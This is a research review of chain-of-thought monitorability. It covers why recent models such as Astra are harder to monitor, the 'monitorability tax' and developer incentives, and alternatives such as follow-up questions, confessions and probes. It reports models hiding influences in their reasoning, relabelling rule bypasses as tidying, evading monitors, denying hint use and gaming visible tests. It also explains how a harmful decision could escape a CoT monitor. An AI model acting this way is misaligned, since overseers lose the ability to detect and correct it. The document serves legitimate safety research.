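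Longer CoTs didn't help a monitor everywhere. In one set of health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its CoTs gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Even Astra's long CoTs were less informative than Sol's on these questions. Astra's final answers, however, were more useful to a monitor than Sol's on this point, because they acknowledged the patient's opinion more often.

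Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better overall with Astra than with Sol, but part of that improvement was misleading. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures as instructed, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

The wording of the CoT also mattered. When Astra worked around a rule in a coding task, it tended to describe the change as ordinary tidying, whereas Sol said more openly that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. Either description would have fit under a "changes made" heading in a template.

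AISI found Astra's raw reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models and more likely to contain phrases with no clear meaning, though a reader could generally follow it. But readers outside OpenAI depend on summaries of the reasoning, and in long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

The best evidence that the necessity argument still holds comes from a test in which OpenAI asked the models to do a software task while secretly solving a mathematics problem. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so Astra couldn't solve them without a CoT. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor that saw both its CoT and its actions detected the extra work every time.

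OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, detection was easy in the mathematics test because the monitor was looking for mathematics in a session that shouldn't have contained any. A harmful plan can be harder to detect because it can share most of its reasoning with honest work.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports similar results for models from more developers. In simulated tests, recent models evaded an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did, but 凤凰网科技 reports that the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions. AISI gave the models explicit instructions when it tested their control over their CoTs, so those results don't show how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use.

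In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers acted to preserve them.

### When the writing is necessary but the monitor still fails

A model may need a CoT for its task without needing it for the part a monitor is checking. Bürger and colleagues separate these cases into four levels, each stricter than the one before. The examples below come from a diagnosis task where the monitor checks whether the patient's age affected the answer.

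| Level | What the model needs the CoT for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but takes age into account in a single pass |
| 2 | Handling the monitored property | Age subtly biases the written reasoning throughout |
| 3 | Many consecutive steps mainly about that property | The model works out at length what the patient's age implies |

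Earlier researchers had found many unfaithful CoTs at level 0, where the text may only justify an answer the model had already reached. Emmons and colleagues argued that this explained the failures, and that a CoT becomes monitorable once the model needs it. Bürger and colleagues also found failures at levels 1 and 2.

They measured failure by comparing how often the CoT mentions an influence with how often the influence must have been at work:

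monitorability score = share of correct answers whose CoT mentions the influence ÷ minimum share that the influence affected

The score can't go above 1. Suppose the patient's age affected at least 20% of a model's correct answers. If 5% of the correct answers have a CoT that mentions this effect, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25.

Adding a heading for age to the template wouldn't solve this problem. The model would write something under it, but age could still influence the answer within a single forward pass, regardless of what the model wrote. The heading would raise the share of CoTs that mention age, and so might raise the score, but it wouldn't make the statements about age true.

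Bürger and colleagues expect CoTs to become monitorable at level 3 if the developer hasn't trained the CoT to look good, the reasoning is readable, and the model has little control over its CoT. Astra's results cast doubt on the last condition. Bürger and colleagues tested much weaker open models, so their results don't show how a model like Astra would behave at any of the levels.

The levels also show a gap in the claim that models can evade monitoring only on tasks that need little reasoning. In a long act of sabotage, a model might need a CoT for the technical work but only a single pass to decide to cause harm. The whole task would then be at level 1, yet the written technical work could all look innocent and the model would not have to state its intention anywhere.

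### Looped models

Another way to increase no-CoT ability is to change the network. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times before writing the next one:

effective depth = number of layers × number of loops

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally loops through them four times, for an effective depth of 192. Extra loops let a model carry out more dependent steps before it writes a token, so they could weaken the necessity argument without making the model larger.

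Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this by running two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess. An AI judge then checked whether the chain of thought stated that the model had relied on the guess. In the harder versions of the test, the prompt also told the model not to reveal the guess's influence.

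Monitorability fell on three of the tasks as the number of loops increased. The table shows the 1.4-billion-parameter model's scores when it was prompted not to mention the guess.

| Task | Four loops (%) | Eight loops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

The number of correct answers stayed about the same on most tasks, and neither task difficulty nor text length fully explained the decline. In some examples, the model with more loops presented the user's guess as a separate check on its own work, or did not mention the guess.

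This is a fairly clean experiment, since only the number of loops changed, not the weights or questions. But the other five tasks showed little change in what the CoT revealed, and the logic task had only 50 questions. Eight loops is also twice the model's normal number. When Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no evidence that the looped models were less monitorable overall. That comparison is less clean because the models also differed in training.

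### Why did Astra become harder to monitor?

*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute that began around Astra's release, when safety researchers objected that the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the position paper (Korbak et al.) that asked developers to measure and report such changes.

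OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater capability. It writes in the system card that it is "fairly confident" it put no significant direct pressure on the CoT through grading, and "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't account for the increase in controllability. It found that the increase correlated with no-CoT ability, and was still investigating the cause.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a broader explanation. Better pretraining has made models more intelligent without written reasoning, and they have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. They also now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they train directly from the reasoning they try to leave alone.

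This last factor is about training, so even OpenAI's account isn't only about capability. OpenAI's November study goes further, finding that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability, and that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a CoT. OpenAI also cautions that no-CoT ability and controllability are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

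Two facts are hard to explain by capability alone. Controllability fell during reinforcement learning in the model OpenAI studied in March but rose during Astra's, so the training or the model must have differed in some way. No-CoT ability also jumped more than eightfold from Sol to Astra on AISI's September figures, though contamination could account for part of the increase.

News reports said that Astra has a looped architecture. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the decline in monitorability has other causes. Doubling the depth could still matter, though it wouldn't allow long stretches of hidden reasoning between tokens. In the embezzlement example, doubling the number of steps a model could manage cut the written results from three to one, although the number of steps may not grow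 in proportion to depth in a real network. OpenAI's statement in the system card is also about controllability, whereas extra loops would be expected to increase no-CoT ability.

The evidence for capability as the cause comes largely from correlations across models. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which more capable models had less monitorable CoTs, possibly because they make fewer mistakes and so need less text to correct them. The link draganover describes between perplexity and no-CoT ability is also a correlation. New models usually combine better data, longer training and a revised architecture, so these correlations can't separate the causes.

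If greater capability alone explains why models need less written reasoning, every developer's models will come to need less of it, and an imposed format can't restore the need. If training or architecture accounts for much of the decline, developers could reverse part of it, perhaps by giving up some performance. OpenAI is investigating whether it can undo the increase in controllability in future training runs.

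## How large is the monitorability tax, and would it grow with competence?

Researchers at OpenAI have used "monitorability tax" for several things that developers give up to keep a model monitorable, so a figure for one of them doesn't measure the total.

### What developers give up

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their model learned to hide its cheating when they penalized its chain of thought (CoT). They used "monitorability tax" to mean giving up strong optimisation of the CoT, which they argued may be necessary if the CoT is to keep revealing misbehaviour.

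Leaving the CoT unsupervised also affects the product. Pachocki writes that OpenAI designed its first reasoning model, o1-preview, to hide the CoT from users mainly to protect it from supervision in the long term. Another aim was to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Customers expect text they can read to be polite and accurate, so a developer would normally train a visible CoT to be both. Developers can also supervise the CoT by accident. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary, mentions that this happened at Anthropic.

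OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), a summary of the company's *Monitoring Monitorability* study, uses the term in two other ways. Both apply to choosing between a large model that thinks briefly and a smaller one that thinks for longer. In one passage, the tax is the smaller model's extra computation, and in another it is a small loss of capability.

The two uses of "monitorability tax" have different baselines. Suppose a large model scores 70% with one unit of computation and would score 74% with three. A smaller model is easier to monitor but needs three units to score 70%. A developer who picks the smaller model uses two more units than the large model needs for the same score, or scores four points lower than the large model would with the same computation. Adding the two figures together would count the same sacrifice twice.

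Developers who keep the reasoning in words may also give up more efficient designs. Latent reasoning, for example, replaces the written CoT with a small number of numerical states inside the network, which reduces the computation needed for each answer but leaves a monitor no text to read.

It isn't certain how much reasoning in words improves monitorability. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared how well monitors detected reliance on a hint in models that reasoned in words and in models that reasoned in latent states. The monitors' success depended more on the task, and on how much of the network's internals they had access to, than on whether the model reasoned in words. But reliance on a hint is much simpler to detect than a long plan to deceive.

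### Smaller models that think for longer

OpenAI had a reason to expect larger models to be harder to monitor. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. But small models might use their chains of thought less effectively, which could make them hard to monitor too.

OpenAI trained a family of models in which the largest used about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Every model then went through reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. OpenAI ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort and recorded how capable and how monitorable it was at each level.

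OpenAI measured capability as the average pass rate on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces programming problems. It measured monitorability with its own suite of 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments. The models' capability scores didn't match exactly, so OpenAI interpolated between the effort levels it had tested to compare models at equal capability.

The smaller model was generally easier to monitor. Instead of deploying a large model at low effort, a developer could deploy a smaller one at higher effort and get comparable capability with a more informative CoT. If the developer would otherwise have spent the extra computation on the large model, choosing the smaller one means accepting what OpenAI describes as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability". OpenAI adds that developers may have to accept such tradeoffs as they deploy more capable models in higher-stakes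 settings.

### How the monitorability score works

OpenAI's score, called g-mean², combines the share of bad cases that a monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model cheats in 50 runs and works honestly in 200. The monitor flags 40 of the 50 and clears 180 of the 200, so the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest runs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. Random guessing scores at most 0.25, when it flags half of the runs.

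Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate if only 1% of runs involve cheating. Multiplying the two rates prevents this but treats them as equally important. If cheating occurs in 10 of 10,000 runs, the monitor in the example would catch eight cases and raise 999 false alarms. A monitor that caught 72% of the cheating and never raised a false alarm would also score 0.72. A company that has to investigate every alarm would much prefer the second monitor, so the same gain in g-mean² can vary widely in usefulness.

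*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the tests were also noisy. These tests change something, such as adding a hint to the question, and check whether a monitor can tell from the CoT that the change altered the answer. OpenAI runs the model 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Suppose a hint has no effect, but by chance the model gives the hinted answer five times with it and three times without. The monitor is then expected to find evidence of an effect that didn't exist, and when it finds none, the model looks unmonitorable.

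The December study kept every question with a measured effect above zero, even though some of those effects could be noise. One of its tests, on deliberate underperformance, seemed to show monitorability falling late in a training run, but Guan and colleagues traced the fall to noise. They now use 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether an effect is real, and the other 12 to calculate the score.

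The same problem may have affected the comparison between model sizes. If hints swayed the larger models less often, more of their cases would have been noise, which would have made them look harder to monitor than they were and exaggerated the tax.

### What the experiment leaves open

OpenAI trained each model only once, so the difference between two sizes could partly reflect chance variation in training, which may be why the medium-sized model was well off the trend of the others. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. If small models perform worse on unfamiliar tasks, the real loss of capability would be larger than the experiment measured.

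OpenAI also left out waiting time. The computation behind an answer is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens, so a model a tenth the size can write ten times as many tokens for the same computation. But it has to write them one after another, so even if it writes three times as fast, the user waits more than three times as long. This hardly matters for an overnight coding job, but it could rule out the smaller model in a voice assistant.

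The monitorability tax may be highest on tasks near the limit of what the best models can do, which are the tasks for which people most want a strong model. A smaller model can replace a large one running at low effort. But when a task needs the largest model at full effort, there may be no smaller model that can do it, however long it reasons, and the developer then has to choose between monitorability and the result.

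An average over 24 environments can also hide low scores in some of them. OpenAI found its models very monitorable overall but very low on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about sycophancy shows up in the chain of thought. A developer could spend more compute on longer reasoning and still have little protection against sycophancy.

The experiment varied model size and reasoning length but let every model reason in its own way, which is its main limitation as evidence on expertise reversal. It gives a reason to think that the monitorability tax grows with model size, but it can't show whether a template that helps a small model would hinder a large one.

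### When monitorability is cheap or free

Bakker and Anwar's compression experiment comes closer to measuring the monitorability tax, because their monitorability training reversed some of the token savings from compression.

| Test | Token savings given up (%) | Lost monitorability recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 19.8 | 56.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.8 | 42.4 |
| AIME | 27.5 | 23.6 |

The obvious alternative is to compress the CoT less. If monitorability falls in proportion to the tokens saved, giving up 20% of the savings would recover 20% of the lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar's training generally beat this baseline, by a wide margin on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but did slightly worse on AIME. They trained on GPQA questions, which may be why the monitorability tax was lowest there. The tax can therefore vary by task, even with the same model and method.

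Sometimes the capability part of the tax is negative. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs from 2025, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, so the models became more capable and at first easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) looked for this effect, which other researchers had called a "free gift", across model families and types of training data. They found that it isn't universal and depends strongly on the training data, particularly on how diverse they are. Astra's control over its CoT rose during reinforcement learning, so developers can't assume that later training runs will be as favorable as those of 2025.

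A readable CoT can also offset part of the monitorability tax by making monitoring more efficient. When OpenAI let monitors of its o4-mini model reason for longer, the monitors' performance improved faster if they could see the CoT than if they saw only actions and answers. A developer who saves money on the model's reasoning by giving up a readable CoT may therefore have to spend more on the monitor.

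### A worked calculation

To add these costs up, a developer has to express them in the same unit. In points of score:

monitorability tax = format cost + computation cost + forgone training gain

The computation cost is what the model would have gained by spending the format's extra tokens on free reasoning. Suppose a model scores 80% when it reasons freely in 1,000 tokens and 81% in 2,000. Under a required format, it writes 2,000 tokens and scores 78%. The format cost is two points (80 minus 78) and the computation cost is one (81 minus 80). Their sum, three points, is the gap at equal computation, which is the fair comparison. The forgone training gain is how much higher the model would have scored if the developer had also optimised the CoT directly.

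The numbers in the next table are invented. Computation and forgone training each account for a one-point loss in every model, and only the format's effect varies. Adding the three effects assumes that they don't influence one another.

| Format cost | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Falling | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
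| Rising | −6 + 1 + 1 = −4 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |

In the bottom row, the weak model's tax is negative because the format adds more to its score than the other two effects subtract. Making the model easier to oversee therefore also improves its net performance. With these numbers, the tax is negative only if the format helps by more than two points.

Fan's results with JSON templates look most like the row where the tax falls with competence. Khan's results with prescriptive rules look more like the row where it rises, as do those of *MAPLE*, though more weakly. As a single developer's models become more competent, the tax could therefore fall for templates that set an answer's layout and rise for rules about how to reach the answer.

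The total can also rise without any expertise reversal. Stronger models need less written reasoning, and a monitor got less information from Astra's shorter CoTs. Suppose the format takes two points from every model, but making the models write enough to be monitorable takes one, two and four points, from weakest to strongest. The totals are then 4, 5 and 7. The strong model loses as much as in the rising row, but a better format could recover at most two of its seven points, compared with five in the rising row.

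Forgone training could eventually become the largest part of the monitorability tax. If better pretraining reduces a model's need for a CoT, as OpenAI found, a developer who wanted to preserve that need might have to limit pretraining. The developer would then give up much of what makes a new model better than the last, and no choice of reasoning format would reduce that loss.

### What a rising tax would do to incentives

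In an invented example, two equally strong developers have customers who care only about which model scores higher. Being able to monitor its own model is worth five points to each developer because it helps find cheating and faults. A developer's payoff is its lead over its rival in points, plus those five points if it accepts the monitorability tax.

| Who pays the tax | This developer's payoff, tax of 4 | This developer's payoff, tax of 7 |
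|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Only this developer | 1 | −2 |
| Only the rival | 4 | 7 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by accepting a tax of four but refusing a tax of seven. At seven, both developers therefore refuse and get nothing, although each would get five if both accepted. This prisoner's dilemma begins as soon as the tax exceeds what monitorability is worth to the developer itself.

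If the monitorability tax grows with competence, a developer can come under strong pressure to drop the format without any change in its attitude to safety. It might gladly use the format on its weak first model, accept a small loss on the second, and face that pressure on the third. Its use of the format on earlier models would therefore be weak evidence of what it will do when the tax is larger. If the tax shrinks with competence, a developer that keeps the format through the difficult early models will find it easier to keep later.

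Monitorability also benefits people other than the developer who bears the tax. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the investigation relied heavily on the agents' CoTs, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). The commentary describes a readable CoT as both a private and a public good, and predicts that developers will sacrifice too much of it by default. In the example, a readable CoT might be worth another ten points to everyone else. Giving up seven points to keep it would then benefit society overall but still leave the developer worse off.

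But the benefit to developers may grow too. The commentary argues that even irresponsible developers will struggle if they can't monitor their systems, since few people will want to use a powerful model that has become unreliable. Pachocki expects progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If monitorability became worth eight points to a developer instead of five, the developer would voluntarily accept a tax of seven. Developers' incentives therefore depend on whether the tax grows faster than the benefit.

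Beliefs about rivals also matter if developers care about the safety of the whole industry. Suppose each developer gains three extra points if both keep their models monitorable. With a tax of seven, staying monitorable is now worth eight points if the rival does too, compared with seven for not doing so. If the rival doesn't, it's still better not to. Each developer will keep its model monitorable as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and a false rumor could make both stop. Pachocki worried about this when news reports described Astra's architecture. In the reply quoted by the commentary, Pachocki wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability "kicked off by confused reporting".

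An enforced rule could make both developers accept the tax. In the original example, with a tax of seven, the penalty for refusing would have to be worth more than two points. The penalty has to exceed the tax minus the private benefit, so it must rise by a point for every point that the tax rises. Pachocki has called for widely mandated safety bars, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI researcher quoted in the commentary, says it should be in everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the commentary calls the promise vague because it doesn't name the limit.

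Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objects to developers coordinating around the CoT, arguing that it is too brittle a foundation for safety and that strategies which depend on it will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replies that this is no reason to break a useful tool early, when nothing can replace it yet. They disagree partly about how long the tax would bring any benefit. According to draganover, both OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing moving beyond CoT monitoring by early December 2026.

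The wording of a shared rule would matter most if required formats do reduce performance more in more competent models. A rule that prescribed a format would impose that loss on every developer, including those who could keep their models monitorable with a smaller loss. The rule could instead set a minimum level of monitorability and let developers choose the method, but auditors would then need a measure they could trust across models, and OpenAI had to correct its own measure within months of publishing it.

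## Can the structure be withdrawn, adapted or moved outside the reasoning?

A teacher gradually removes worked examples so that the student learns to solve problems alone. A format imposed for oversight instead serves whoever reads the reasoning. An engineer who can work out the resistance of two parallel loads in her head doesn't need the three-step calculation, but the inspector who has to approve the wiring still needs to see it, however skilled the engineer is.

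If a format starts to hold back a strong model, research on teaching suggests withdrawing it. But as UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* points out, the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust AI systems that take on longer and more autonomous tasks. Developers give those tasks to their strongest models, so a developer who followed the teaching research would keep the format on weaker models but remove it from the ones that do the most unsupervised work.

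The conflict matters less if a monitor no longer learns anything from the format, since dropping it loses nothing. Otherwise the developer has to put the structure somewhere else. It could appear only during training, a second model could add it to a finished solution, or the developer could question the model after it has answered.

### Fading the support during training

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automated fading for language models. A student model learns by reinforcement learning with help from a teacher model, GPT-5.5. Every ten training steps, the teacher checks success rates, reads some of the failed attempts and writes hints, which software adds to the student's training prompts. The teacher tests each new hint on tasks kept out of training, comparing it with the old hint and with no hint. It also sets how often the student sees each hint, up to half of the time.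 The student gets no hints in the final test.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one student kept failing to heat objects. The teacher read four failed attempts and found that the student had repeatedly gone to the stove or the coffee machine but never to the microwave, the only appliance in the game that heats things. The teacher then rewrote the hint for heating tasks. In another run, the teacher started with general procedures, had almost stopped giving hints by about step 80, and later added short reminders about the remaining mistakes.

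The table compares students trained with AutoScaffold and students trained by reinforcement learning alone, all tested without hints.

| Task | Student model | Reinforcement learning alone (%) | AutoScaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7 | 93.9 |
| Questions that need a search | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 46.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| Competition mathematics | Nemotron-1.5B | 60.4 | 62.4 |
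| Simple GPU programs | Qwen3-8B | 59 | 63 |

Most of the comparison figures come from earlier papers rather than new runs, so differences in setup could explain some of the smaller gains.

Hints help this kind of training only if they aren't too strong. The student attempts each task several times and learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from. When each of G attempts succeeds with probability p:

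chance of a mixed result = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight attempts, as in ALFWorld, this chance is about 8% when p is 1% or 99%, and about 99% when p is 50%. The student therefore learns as little from a hint that gives away the solution as from an impossible task. The teacher is instructed to start withdrawing a strategy once the student succeeds more than half the time without it.

Support that never changed lowered the student's scores in these experiments. When every training prompt included the strategies, the student later scored 86.0% on ALFWorld, slightly below the 86.7% it scored after training without hints. With a fixed set of hints from another project, it scored 78.6%.

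This looks like expertise reversal, but it is weak evidence about how much a format reduces performance. The test removed the hints, so a student that had always had them was working in unfamiliar conditions. A format imposed for oversight would remain when the model is in use. The students were also small, with at most eight billion parameters.

AutoScaffold also does nothing to help a monitor, because the teacher keeps the hints that help the student succeed, whether or not they make the student's reasoning easier to follow. Bakker and Anwar come closer to an adaptive method for oversight, because they reward a chain of thought (CoT) for being informative and let the model choose its layout. Such training could also teach a model to shape its CoT at will, but they found no meaningful increase in CoT controllability on GPQA after adjusting for CoT length.

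### Translating a finished solution

Kim and Lee moved the structure out of the reasoning. In the original prover-verifier game, by Kirchner and colleagues, one model had to both find the answer and present it in a checkable form. Kim and Lee divided this work between a solver, which they trained only to solve problems correctly, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution for a weaker verifier. The solver and translator both started as Llama 2 7B.

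The game then trains only the translator and the verifier. In its honest role, the translator earns reward for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one, which makes the verifier harder to fool.

The translated solutions were correct on 56.9% of the test problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver's solutions and 22.3% for those from the ordinary game, so on these figures the legibility tax almost disappears.

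That result is less impressive than it looks, because the translator's prompt included the solver's answer and instructed it to end with that answer, which it did in 99.8% of cases. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful whenever its answer matches the solver's. The prompt also instructed the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but no part of the reward depended on this.

The evidence on legibility is weaker. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and report only that they became shorter and more structured. One of their examples shows why such text may not be easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The untrained translator wrote out every step, including 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, it gave the 42 and the 126 and then wrote "Answer: 168". The sneaky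 translator gave the same two steps and answered 126. These last two texts differ mainly in the final number, and neither includes the addition that would show which answer is right.

When the solver was wrong, the reward penalized a translation that the verifier found less convincing than average as heavily as one that changed the answer. Training therefore pushed the translator to make even wrong solutions fairly convincing.

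Kim and Lee didn't test their other explanation for the legibility tax, that the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its proof. If that explanation is right, a reasoning model might avoid most of the tax without a separate translator, because it already reasons in private before writing a tidy answer.

### Checking an answer without seeing where it came from

The main objection to translation is that it can show an answer is right without showing how the solver reached it. In the diagnosis example, a translator could turn the solver's notes into a clear argument from the laboratory values to the disease, and a doctor could check every line and agree. If the patient's sex had led the solver to favour that diagnosis, the translation would omit this because it wasn't in the solver's notes.

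Even the solver's own text may not be the source of its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies models that settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning, and finds that this happens mainly when the answer is correct. A perfect translation of such a text would still show only how the model justified its answer, rather than how it reached it.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If a proof is valid, how the model found it doesn't matter. How the model wrote a program also matters little if the checks cover everything the program must and must not do. But they seldom do, and a model that writes code to pass only the visible tests can still give a neat explanation of that code. A reader who wants to know whether the model meant to cheat needs the original reasoning.

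One advantage of translation is that only the translator is trained to satisfy a verifier, so the solver doesn't learn to make its reasoning look good. A developer can keep the solver's CoT for monitors and give the translation to users. The CoT may still be hard to read, since Kirchner and colleagues found that people made more errors when checking solutions from a model trained for correctness alone.

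### Asking after the answer

A developer can also let the model reason and answer freely, then ask it what it did. Asking can't lower the model's score, because it has already answered.

In December 2025, OpenAI tried asking four of its reasoning models, from o3-mini to GPT-5 Thinking, a follow-up question after they had answered. The question was about the property being monitored, such as whether the model had made meaningful use of a hint, and the original prompt, CoT and answer stayed in the context. A monitor then read both the old and new CoTs. Monitorability improved, most of all when the model had first answered at low reasoning effort, and asking repeatedly improved it further.

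The follow-up question helped the monitor less when it saw only the model's reply and not the new CoT. OpenAI concludes that the models weren't forthcoming in their replies but revealed more in their reasoning. The method therefore still depends on a readable CoT. OpenAI calls the results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question.

Follow-up questions use computation only when someone asks them. If the developer follows up on 2% of responses, and each follow-up uses half as many tokens as the original response, total computation rises by 1%. A required format that doubles the length of every CoT raises it by about 100%.

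Asking afterwards may also avoid the drop in accuracy that can come with demanding disclosure in advance. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with planted hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Without instructions to report hints, the models mentioned them in only 20.7% of responses. In a further experiment, telling some of the models to look for hints and report them before answering lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%. The share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to it. The conditions didn't use matched questions, so differences in question difficulty may explain some of these changes.

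According to Mehta, the instruction also made models report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. That figure is doubtful because the scoring program searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it would have counted "I don't notice any hints" as a report.

When Mehta asked afterwards instead, the models reported noticing the hint 99.4% of the time. But the wording of the follow-up question all but implied that there was a hint, and Mehta gives no figure for test questions that had none. The breakdown of results is more useful. Of the 382 cases in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it, the follow-up question revealed this in only 65, and Mehta records a denial in the other 317. The models may have admitted seeing the hint but denied its influence, which is what a monitor most needs to know about.

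Some models also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to four traits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A developer would need to know a model's rate of false confessions before acting on its answers.

### Reports written with or after the answer

Follow-up questions can have a fixed structure of their own. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward scores the confession only for honesty and never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting that it cheated does not reduce the model's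 reward.

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the total includes cases where the model complied. Confessions also worked when the model had answered without a chain of thought, so they could be useful if models come to need less written reasoning.

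Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions with CoTs on OpenAI's monitorability tests. A monitor that used confessions did worse than one that read the CoT in many cases, though confessions helped in some. Many of these tests measure whether a hint or a bias influenced the model, and such influence doesn't really break an instruction. Barak and colleagues also consider the rigid structure a limitation, because a model may answer the form's questions honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

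The timing of the report may matter as much as its layout. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs, each showing an agent whose last database query had never returned. Each log was followed by a question that only the missing data could answer. The model was asked to answer the question and, in the same response, add a structured record with a section for anything unresolved.

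In about 70% of cases, the model wrote there that nothing remained open. The missing data appeared in the record only when it also appeared in the answer, so a reader learned nothing extra from the record. When Rocchia asked directly whether any data was missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs in the pool from which the 100 came. Adding "Be honest in your response" also worked better than the long template. According to an AI judge, the answers left out the problem in 9 cases with that sentence, 70 with the template and 73 with neither.

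The result comes from one model at low reasoning effort, reading invented logs. But it went against Rocchia's own interest, since Rocchia created the tool that the template comes from. It suggests that a heading for problems doesn't make a model report them, even when the model can easily find them.

### Looking inside the model

A developer with access to a model's internal activations can use a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a property such as lying from those activations, instead of relying on what the model writes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked models that had used an answer key whether they would have given the same answer without it. In all but the smallest models, the best probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and at most 7% of the honest replies.

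*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) applied probes at the end of the chain of thought to tell whether a hint had changed the answer. For the Qwen and Gemma models, the probes did much better than a monitor reading the text, and for Llama they did slightly better. Probes don't restrict how a model reasons, but a user or auditor who sees only text can't run them, and each probe detects only what it was trained to detect.

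### What each option preserves

| Option | Accuracy | Checkable answers | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the format in use | at risk if format cost rises | yes, if the answer depends on the written steps | only what the format brings out |
| Use structure only in training | kept or improved | no | no more than before |
| Translate the finished solution | almost unchanged | perhaps, but untested with people | only in the solver's own CoT |
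| Ask a follow-up question | unchanged | no | some, mostly in the new CoT |
| Train the model to confess | answer's reward unchanged | shows which instructions the answer broke | some, on the points the form covers |
| Probe the activations | unchanged | no | some, for the property the probe detects |

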